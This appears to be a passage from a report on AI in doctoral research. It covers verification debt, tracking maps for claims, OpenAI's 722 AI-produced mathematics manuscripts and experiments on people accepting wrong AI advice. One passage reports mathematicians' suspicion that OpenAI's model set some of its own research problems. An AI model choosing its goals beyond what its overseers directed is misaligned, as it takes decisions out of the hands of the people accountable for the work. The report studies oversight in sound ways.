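Bashir Al-Hashimi, a vice-president of King's College London, and Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, think AI now influences every stage of research but needs expert supervision at each (*AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, 2026). They say research still has the same six stages: choosing a problem, assessing what is known, generating hypotheses, doing the research, interpreting the results and communicating them. An LLM can list a field's most cited papers, for example, but scholars disagree about which papers matter most. It can also suggest research questions that sound sophisticated, but in their view it struggles to tell whether a question is open or worth years of work.

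They say doctoral supervision is changing the most, from a two-way relationship into a three-way partnership. The student brings curiosity, creativity and effort. The LLM brings computing power and quick access to knowledge. The supervisor brings wisdom, values and judgment, and looks after the student's intellectual growth and ethical practice. People and the LLM also review each other's contributions. A student might check the LLM's summary for errors and bias, then ask it to list the assumptions behind her hypothesis and reverse each one. The LLM cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the consequences.

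Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Rethinking Research*, calls LLMs "co-creators, not co-supervisors or co-authors", though he adds "at least not just yet!" In an exercise he gives new doctoral students, the student reads three key papers and summarises them without an LLM, then brings the summary and her prompts to a meeting. She and her supervisor then compare her summary with the model's and discuss where the model helped and where it misled. The supervisor does the same exercise, so they can compare prompts too.

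The order matters because the student forms her own view before seeing the AI's. The supervisor also knows the papers well enough to catch mistakes. But an LLM may do well on three famous papers and badly on an obscure one, so a student who did only this exercise might trust it too much. Al-Hashimi intends it as early training for problems nobody has solved yet.

Al-Hashimi and Jennings accept that AI may fully automate discovery in narrow cases, but call this "neither realistic nor desirable as a general model". They think that AI can support critical thinking but cannot replace people's intellectual responsibility for it, that capability without judgment undermines trust, and that someone has to answer for the work. They also argue that researchers save energy when they direct an AI system towards promising hypotheses, because it has fewer possibilities to explore. This last argument is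 the weakest, because they give no figures and a laboratory may run more searches if each one uses less energy.

### How verification debt builds up

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), Al-Hashimi's later work with Abdulkadir Celik of the University of Southampton, covers what can go wrong in more detail, describing how unchecked AI contributions become a liability.

1. **AI produces work faster than people can evaluate it.** An analysis may take moments to generate, but checking it can mean reading the sources, rerunning the code or asking another expert. Length is a poor guide to the time this takes. One short sentence may contain an assumption that needs days of investigation, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to check.
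2. **The output exceeds what the reader can take in.** Even with enough time, she may lack the expertise or attention to see how the parts depend on each other. Experienced researchers can also lose track of which statements came from evidence and which from the AI. Putting off the check makes this worse, because the sources and earlier decisions become harder to reconstruct.
3. **Someone relies on the unchecked output.** Debt begins only here. A speculative idea can stay unchecked for months without creating any debt, provided everyone can see that it is provisional. Once it supports an experiment, an analysis or another claim, the debt starts to grow.

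In the earlier study of 600 pupils, 90 missed the second reading test. Suppose the AI agent suggests that those 90 would have gained as much as the others. The student has no verification debt while this suggestion is only a note in her file. She takes on the debt when she relies on the suggestion to leave the 90 out of the average gain, even if the agent turns out to be right.

Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that the debt metaphor has limits. Unlike a borrower, a research team doesn't know how much it owes until it checks. Researchers can also never establish every proposition beyond doubt, and trying to would bring research to a halt, so they should find out which unchecked contributions matter for the next important decision.

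### A map of what rests on what

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose tracking the debt with a shared map of the project, which they call a topology. Its entries are questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. Arrows between entries show relationships, such as a source supporting a claim or a claim resting on an assumption. Each entry also records whether it came from a person or an AI system and whether anyone has checked it. For important entries, the map lists a reviewer and the decision gate by which the check is due.

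Who proposed a claim doesn't determine how well supported it is, since a professor's idea may be wrong and an AI's idea may become reliable after an independent check. A citation supports a claim only after someone has read the paper and found the evidence there.

The table below applies the map to the reading study, with invented figures. The 510 pupils who took both tests gained six points on average. The 60 weak readers among them gained nine, and the other 450 gained 5.6. The supervisor then has the 90 absent pupils, 70 of them weak readers, take the second test late.

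| Entry | Content | Proposed by | After the late test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did reading scores rise under the new method? | Student | Stays open |
| Source | The file of test scores | School | Needs the 90 late scores |
| Assumption | The absent pupils would have gained as much as the rest | AI agent | Fails: on average they gained nothing |
| First claim | Pupils gained 6 points on average | Student | Returns to review; the gain falls to 5.1 |
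| Second claim | Weak readers gained most | AI agent | Returns to review; they gained 4.2 points and the others 5.4 |
| Test | Give the absent pupils the second test | Supervisor | Done |
| Outcome | Schools should offer the method to weak readers first | Student | Loses its support |

The first claim still holds in a weaker form, but the second is now false, so the recommendation that depended on it is no longer justified. The student would lose a few weeks to the mistake if the gate before the outcome stayed closed until the test was done. But if she had already published the recommendation and a colleague had designed a new study around it, both would need to be reviewed again.

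Corrections are easy to trace along a chain like this one but harder to trace in what Celik and Al-Hashimi call a mesh, where several claims share evidence and one revised assumption may affect them all. Celik and Al-Hashimi are also wary of rings, in which claims support each other in a circle. If three AI agents agree after reading the same flawed summary, the student still has only one piece of evidence.

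### Who controls the gates

The person formally accountable for the work controls the gates, sets what the AI agents may do and decides who checks what. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how this works in teams of different sizes:

- **Two-way:** An independent researcher works with one or more AI agents and controls the gates herself. If a claim lies outside her field, she should assign it to a suitable reviewer and keep the gate closed until that person has finished.
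- **Three-way:** A supervisor controls the gates for a doctoral student who works with AI. The student must still understand and defend the research. AI agents may point out gaps in her knowledge, but the supervisor judges whether an apparent gap is ignorance, unfamiliar vocabulary or a reasonable disagreement.
- **Multi-way:** In a larger team, members check the claims that fall within their expertise. The principal investigator keeps control of the important gates.

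The accountable person may open a gate before every check is complete by explicitly accepting the remaining debt. This is sensible because some checks would take years, but a busy supervisor could accept everything. The map would then show an examiner whom to question, but it would not have prevented any errors. The independent overseer whom Baum and Laux recommend would be useful at the most important gates.

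Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest including a short version of the map with some theses and papers. Examiners could ask why the supervisor opened a particular gate, or how the conclusion would change if one assumption were wrong. Without this record, they argue, unchecked work passes to examiners and reviewers who have less time and context than the original team.

### 722 manuscripts and too few readers

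Celik and Al-Hashimi use OpenAI as their example of results being produced faster than people can check them. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results, that were produced largely by an unreleased AI model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each group (an invented figure), checking them all would take one person more than eight years.

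Computers can do some of this work. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But Lean cannot check whether the code states the problem mathematicians meant to solve, or whether the written paper contains the same proof.

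This became an issue with the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Still, anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean check was relying on an argument the computer had not checked.

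OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after it published them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This is a real case of one failed check reopening the work that depends on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

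These 17 papers cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody had independently checked most of the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some papers are also hard to check because experts can't follow them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

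By Celik and Al-Hashimi's definition, a manuscript creates debt only if someone uses it, and people have reason to use these manuscripts. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, had simplified his work. He also said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. A doctoral student who builds on such a theorem should mark it as unchecked, and her supervisor should not let the thesis treat it as established.

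### Three modes of working with AI

Celik and Al-Hashimi give people control of the gates no matter how the team works. In *Cognitio Emergens* (2025), Xule Lin of Imperial College London focuses more on how authority over knowledge shifts during a project, and describes three modes.

In directed mode, people use AI as a tool. They choose the problem and method, interpret the results and check the output before using it. For example, a student might tell the AI exactly which statistical model to run. In contributory mode, the AI also raises points that nobody asked for, but people still make the final decisions. It might notice that most of the absent pupils in a study were weak readers and suggest that the analysis is flawed.

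In partnership mode, people and AI build on each other's contributions until it is hard to say who contributed what. For example, an AI might propose a new way to think about how children learn to read. A student then refines the idea, the AI simulates the revised version, and the student interprets the results.

Lin expects teams to move back and forth between these modes, which, unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, are not steps on a scale of automation. He suggests partnership mode for brainstorming and directed mode for checking. He warns that partnership mode carries the greatest risk of "epistemic alienation", in which researchers formally endorse a result that they cannot fully explain or defend.

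Partnership mode also makes the map, which records where each important idea came from, harder to fill in accurately. If the student and the AI have rewritten a claim 20 times between them, neither "person" nor "AI" accurately describes its source. The map could still show who checked the claim, which matters more for deciding whether to rely on it.

Lin writes that in partnership mode, effective authority over knowledge shifts from individual people to the human–AI system. He acknowledges that this raises questions about accountability. A university would have to answer these questions before using the mode for anything important, because a misconduct panel can question the student but not the combined system. Lin also says that his practical advice has not been extensively validated and that the framework is less suited to heavily regulated settings.

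### Whether AI is a partner

Like Lin, *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the language of partnership, describing AI as moving "from assistant to collaborator". Lin's own example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. He says researchers described it as an epistemic partner, but a system that returns a prediction when a researcher asks for one looks more like his directed mode. Al-Hashimi and Jennings include AI in a three-way partnership, but they end by calling AI systems "powerful tools" and also describe the LLMs that helped them draft the article as tools.

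The objection to calling an AI a "partner" is that the word can hide who is responsible for the work. If the reading study is wrong, the AI faces no consequences. A student who thinks of the AI as the third member of the team may also assume that it has done its share of the checking.

Calling AI a "tool" can also mislead. An agent that decides how an analysis treats 90 absent pupils shapes the result far more than a calculator does, and it may do so without anyone noticing. "Partnership" therefore describes AI's influence fairly well but its accountability poorly. The word does little harm in a prospectus, but a university's regulations should name the people who approve each step.

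### What the map costs and what it can hide

Keeping records takes time away from research. If a project produced 200 AI contributions and each took ten minutes to record, recording them all would take about 33 hours. Recording only the 30 that important decisions depend on would take five hours, but someone would have to choose the 30 and might leave out a contribution that looks minor, such as a rule about absent pupils.

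Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest AI agents could draft and update the map, while people correct it and decide what counts as checked. This would save typing, but the draft is another AI output that somebody has to check, and a missing arrow is harder to spot than a wrong one. By the rule for when review is worthwhile, the map is justified only if it helps people catch enough additional errors to make up for the hours it takes.

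Nobody yet knows whether it does. Celik and Al-Hashimi call their scheme a set of testable propositions and suggest comparing it with ordinary AI-assisted research. The studies would measure how many important errors researchers catch, whether they pass gates on adequate evidence and how long the records take to keep. They would also test whether researchers can explain and revise their work once the AI is taken away, because a map could improve a student's thesis without improving the student's own skills.

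A tidy map could even make scrutiny worse. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that a polished diagram may lend authority to a weak argument, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. The reading study has a worse problem, because its map leaves out the assumption that the pupils would not have improved without the new method. The study had no comparison group, and children often read better after a few more months at school anyway. Even if every entry were checked and every gate properly opened, the study would not show that the method worked. An examiner should therefore ask first what is missing from the map.

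### Claims that age quickly

Any proposal that gives people a role because AI cannot fill it may soon be out of date. In January 2026 Al-Hashimi described an arrangement in which people decide which questions matter and LLMs "do not choose the problems for us". Infobae reports that by October several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had set some of its own problems. They doubted anyone at the company would have thought of questions so specialised or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

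In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru cites a newspaper report that researchers have since verified the proof. This case makes it unwise to design doctoral supervision on the assumption that AI will never be able to judge which problems are worth solving, though it doesn't show that AI can do so now.

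Al-Hashimi and Jennings anticipate this objection. They note that AI enthusiasts expect any claim about what AI cannot do to be outdated very soon, and reply that more powerful systems make human responsibility more necessary. This is a good reply on accountability, because an editor or examination board needs a person to question however capable the AI becomes. It is a weaker defense of the claim that supervisors have better judgment. If an AI system became better than most supervisors at spotting a weak research question, a department would have good reason to let it challenge their choices. The supervisor would still have to explain to the student, and perhaps to the funder, why she had approved the project.

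## Laboratory experiments: why people accept wrong AI advice

A supervisor who controls every decision point in a project can still approve a bad analysis because the AI made it look finished. In the 1990s, psychologists measured this kind of error in simulated cockpits and found that an automated aid can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching the aid's mistakes. Experiments with LLMs have since produced similar results.

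### The cockpit experiments

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of whether automation biases decisions. In the study, 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computerised aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, the student had to press the right button. The aid displayed messages showing which button to press for each event. The experimenters told the students that these messages could be missing or wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

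In six of the 100 events, the aid displayed nothing, and in another six it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid works properly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid displays nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid displays a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
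| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains of the unaided students' total after subtracting the other two rows. They never saw a wrong instruction, so they had none to follow.)

The aid raised the overall score in the bottom row by five events, but the students who had it handled fewer than half of its 12 failures correctly. With these numbers, buying the aid would be reasonable if all errors were equally serious. But if the students had relied on it just as heavily when it failed more often, its advantage would have disappeared at about 20 failures in 100 events.

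Only one student with the aid made no errors of commission, and 23 per cent followed all six wrong instructions. On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so too much faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

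### The average effect of combining people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23, a small loss.

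In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The pair could therefore do better than either the person or the AI alone only if the person knew when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Across all the experiments, the combination gained 0.46 over the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and lost 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was better.

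The type of task also mattered. The combination lost 0.27 when participants chose from fixed options, as a marker does when assigning a grade, and gained 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to be sure the gain was real, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

The results varied widely between experiments, and most of the systems were older than today's LLMs. Comparison with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, is also a demanding test, since a department often doesn't know in advance which that will be. If the department's rules require a person to decide, AI alone isn't an option, and the gain of 0.64 over unaided people is more relevant.

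### Measuring reliance

Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, as it did in the cockpit. Researchers therefore also measure the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. Both should be close to 100 per cent. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start reveal little about reliance, so a stricter version of these measures counts only initial disagreements in which one of them was right.

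Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the strict version. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. Then they saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and either kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. (No group took a second look without CORA, so part of the gain may come from thinking twice.)

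Of the 736 decisions, 219 were informative about reliance:

- In 171, the doctor was wrong and CORA was right. The doctors switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these, so they accepted 64.3 per cent of the right advice.
- In 48, the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these, so they rejected 64.6 per cent of the wrong advice.

The doctors abandoned their own answers in 64 per cent of the first group and 35 per cent of the second. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, since the rates would otherwise have been equal.

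When doctors thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These groups are small, and the supporting citations were not assigned at random, so a doctor who was already inclined to switch may have judged the sources more generously. Going by the citations was usually sensible, since CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most of the doctors who rated it found a supporting source, and on 66 per cent of the others.

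A supervisor who opens the papers cited for an AI-written claim is doing what these doctors did. This is better than not opening them, but she could still read a source as supporting a false claim.

### Wrong advice from LLMs

In most everyday use, AI systems make errors too rarely for a short experiment to show how people respond to them, so researchers plant errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

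Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent and those with the flawed ones 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The abstract of a talk, KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), describes the drop as relative to unassisted doctors, but the comparison group also had AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice. The trial shows that a course on AI didn't make doctors immune to its errors, but it can't show whether they would have done better without AI.

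*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested people both with and without AI, using questions in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 359 people each answered seven questions, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, selected at random, with a short explanation.

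People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those who had it scored 71.0 per cent on questions where it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent where it was set to give a wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with hardly any scrutiny instead of working one out themselves.

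The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's harm. Many of the people who followed its wrong answer would probably have given the same answer alone, since it was the tempting one. They also chose when to consult the chatbot, and may have done so when they were stuck. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer estimate.

### Why people accept wrong advice

**Workload and time pressure.** In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question, which lowered unaided accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. But these participants followed the chatbot's wrong advice about as often as people with no time limit (72 against 75 per cent). The time limit seems to have hurt them instead because those who rejected a wrong answer more often replaced it with another wrong answer. A tired examiner may therefore distrust an AI's mark and still fail to work out the right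 one.

**Errors that are hard to see.** Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had actually written these suggestions themselves, modelling the errors on ones that LLMs had made. The workers caught 82 per cent of the errors with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those with a figure from the wrong row or column, but only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the rules for which emissions count.

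In the reading study, a supervisor would probably notice if a chart showed 6,000 pupils instead of 600. She would be less likely to notice if the agent had dropped the wrong pupils, because everything on the page would still be consistent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer to an output more often when it is harder to confirm independently.

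**Fluent output and confidence.** LLMs write in the same assured style whether they are right or wrong, which may make people more likely to accept their mistakes. Chanda's result on citations fits this explanation but doesn't test it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that none of the studies it identified had directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse. The evidence on people's own confidence is better. Participants with access to Shaw and Nave's chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for those without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. Their confidence also didn't fall significantly as they met more wrong answers. A co-author's confidence in an AI-assisted analysis may therefore be weaker evidence that the analysis is right than her confidence would have been without the AI.

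**Lack of experience.** *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. According to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. These results suggest that a first-year doctoral student might gain more from an AI system than her supervisor does, but be less likely to notice its mistakes.

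**Rare errors.** The theory predicts that people stop looking for errors that almost never occur. The experiments offer little support for this so far, mostly because they plant so many errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. The researchers counted 12 readings in which a pathologist did harm by adopting the AI's mistake. That rate, one for every ten wrong predictions, was far lower than the radiologists' rate. But the two groups differed in much besides the AI's error rate, and the pathologists knew they were in a trial. A proper test would vary the error rate and continue for months, until people had stopped expecting mistakes.

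**Attitudes to AI.** Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their workers a week before the experiment. Those who viewed AI and automation more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. A university that lets its keenest AI users volunteer to oversee a system may therefore be choosing the people least likely to catch its errors.

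### Which remedies worked

Skitka's second experiment tested ways to get people to check an aid's instructions. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. In training, one group learned that they could verify the instructions, another that they must, and a third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Only the lesson about errors made a clear difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among those told they could verify. Those told they must verify followed 3.3, too small a difference to rule out chance. The "Verify" prompt had no effect.

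Adding a second person didn't help either, even though both people were responsible for watching the same displays. Nothing Skitka tried reduced errors of omission. This is discouraging for universities, which usually respond to a failed check by requiring another person to sign off.

**Training.** The lesson about errors was easy to give and helped with one kind of mistake. The evidence for longer courses is harder to interpret. KAUST credits an AI literacy programme with a gain of 27.5 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy. That figure appears to come from *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in which all 60 doctors took the training before the experiment began. Comparing them can show how LLM access affects trained doctors, but it can't isolate the effect of the training. The doctors in Qazi's study had 20 hours of training,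 and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. They compared different experiments, so an individual design could still help or harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

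The form of an AI's explanation seems to affect whether people accept wrong advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats in radiology. According to a trade-press summary, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best when the LLM set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. One possible reason is that step-by-step reasoning lets a reader find the faulty step, while a list gives them nothing to check. If this holds outside radiology, a supervisor should ask the AI agent why it excluded the 90 pupils, rather than ask for a list of defensible ways to handle missing data.

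One proposed remedy for accepting wrong AI advice is to decide before seeing it, as students do in Al-Hashimi's exercise for new doctoral students. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better in both arrangements than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement reliably beat the AI alone. The trial doesn't show that people should go first, at least for accuracy. In Chanda's study, the doctors all committed to an answer first, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 answers on which they were right and CORA was wrong.

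Deciding first also leaves a record of what the person thought, which a department needs to calculate the strict measures of reliance. But somebody has to do the whole task unaided, which cancels most of the time the AI was meant to save. That is practical for a sample of scripts or applications, and probably for the few choices in a thesis that matter most.

**Making people justify their corrections.** Beck and colleagues required half their workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also spoiled fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was therefore about the same as that of the other workers (68 per cent against 66, a gap that disappeared after statistical adjustment). The extra work made people more willing to accept suggestions, good or bad. This suggests that the grants chair who must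 file a report each time she overrules the AI will do so less often, which helps only if most of the changes she no longer makes would have been mistakes.

**Accountability.** Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran simulated flights with airline-style automated cockpits and told some pilots that they would be accountable for aspects of their performance. This had no significant effect, which suggests that naming a responsible person in a policy document won't by itself make that person check more carefully. But pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable causes more checking, since careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming information that had never been there, which is a good reason not to rely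 on reviewers' own accounts of how they checked.

**Pay and feedback.** Beck and colleagues offered half their workers the chance of a 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth, but it made no meaningful difference. But in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92 against 88 per cent), so the improvement didn't come from distrusting the chatbot in general.

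This is the best result of any remedy here, though people still followed more than half of the wrong advice. Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so they can't say which of them worked. Feedback seems the more likely explanation because Beck's bonus had no effect, but that bonus was small and few workers could win it. Feedback also requires somebody to know the right answer already. An examination board could give feedback using scripts that senior examiners have already marked. A supervisor approving new research usually can't get feedback in time.

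### When people trust AI too little

Most of these remedies aim to make people more suspicious, which can also lead to mistakes. The doctors in Chanda's study abandoned 17 right answers for wrong ones from CORA, but in 61 cases they did not accept CORA's right answer when their own was wrong. Under-reliance therefore caused more than three times as many errors as over-reliance. If a warning had led them to ignore CORA, their accuracy would have gone back to 70.8 per cent.

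*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, some of whom could use an LLM alongside conventional resources. Those with the LLM scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only conventional resources, so the doctors who could use it evidently didn't get its full benefit. They may have distrusted it, and they may also have asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

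Psychologists call a general preference for human over automated decisions *algorithm aversion*. In earlier research summarised by Beck and colleagues, including 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and others, people lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was more accurate than people were. Experience with an algorithm can reduce this distrust. But people don't always start out averse. Shaw and Nave cite work on "algorithm appreciation", in which people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human one on structured tasks.

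In Beck's experiment, half the workers saw three wrong suggestions at the start and half saw three right ones, but this had no clear effect on how they handled the next seven. If early mistakes always put people off an algorithm, the first group should have rejected more of the later suggestions. Perhaps the workers judged each figure separately because they could look it up in a table. Someone who can't check a recommendation, such as an admissions officer reading a predicted score, has to rely more on the system's reputation.

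Scepticism can also appear more useful in an experiment than it would be in practice. Beck's sceptical workers were more accurate overall, but four of the seven suggestions that counted towards their scores were wrong, and the sceptics also changed more of the right ones. In a system that makes five errors in every 100 outputs, there are 19 right outputs for each wrong one, so the same sceptics might spoil more outputs than they correct. (The rule for when review is worthwhile includes both effects.) Even a good reviewer can change a right output when the material is difficult. One of Beck's suggestions was technically correct, but workers had to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why, and only 21 per cent handled it correctly.

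### From short tasks to academic work

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it is in most systems that a university would consider using. About half of the advice was wrong in Shaw and Nave's experiments, as were three of the six recommendations in Qazi's treatment group. The rates at which participants accepted wrong advice therefore shouldn't be copied into a risk assessment. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 80 per cent of wrong answers, but they were answering trick questions, which is very different from marking. A department shouldn't conclude from that figure that its markers would accept 80 per cent of an AI's wrong marks.

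Academics have some advantages over the people in these experiments. Beck's workers spent less than a minute on most tables, and Qazi's doctors had about 12 minutes per case. A supervisor can take a week, rerun the code or ask a statistician. She also knows her field, and experience gave the radiologists some protection against wrong advice. But she may not use the extra time. If she receives 40 pages shortly before a deadline, she may give each claim less attention than Beck's workers gave an emissions table.

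Academic work is harder in other ways. Every experiment described here needed a right answer so that the researchers could score the participants, but questions such as how original a grant proposal is or how best to treat absent pupils often have none. The mistakes that matter most in a thesis also tend to resemble the ones Beck's workers usually missed, where every number is copied correctly but the reasoning behind it is wrong. Newer LLMs than the ones in these trials probably make fewer obvious mistakes, which improves accuracy but means that a larger share of the mistakes left for reviewers to find is subtle.

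Comparisons within an experiment carry over to real work better than its percentages. A "Verify" label that students ignored in a simulator would probably not work well on a marking screen, though a department could easily test this by planting known errors in a reviewer's ordinary work. It should also plant outputs known to be right, to show whether the reviewer is catching errors or just rejecting a lot, and withdraw all the planted items before they affect anyone.

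A small test would give only a rough estimate. If she caught 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent. That range is above the break-even rate of just over 35 per cent in the earlier illustration, so the result would suggest that her checking was worthwhile. It would not show that she was better than a colleague who caught nine.

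## Experiments on AI-run research that stops for human approval

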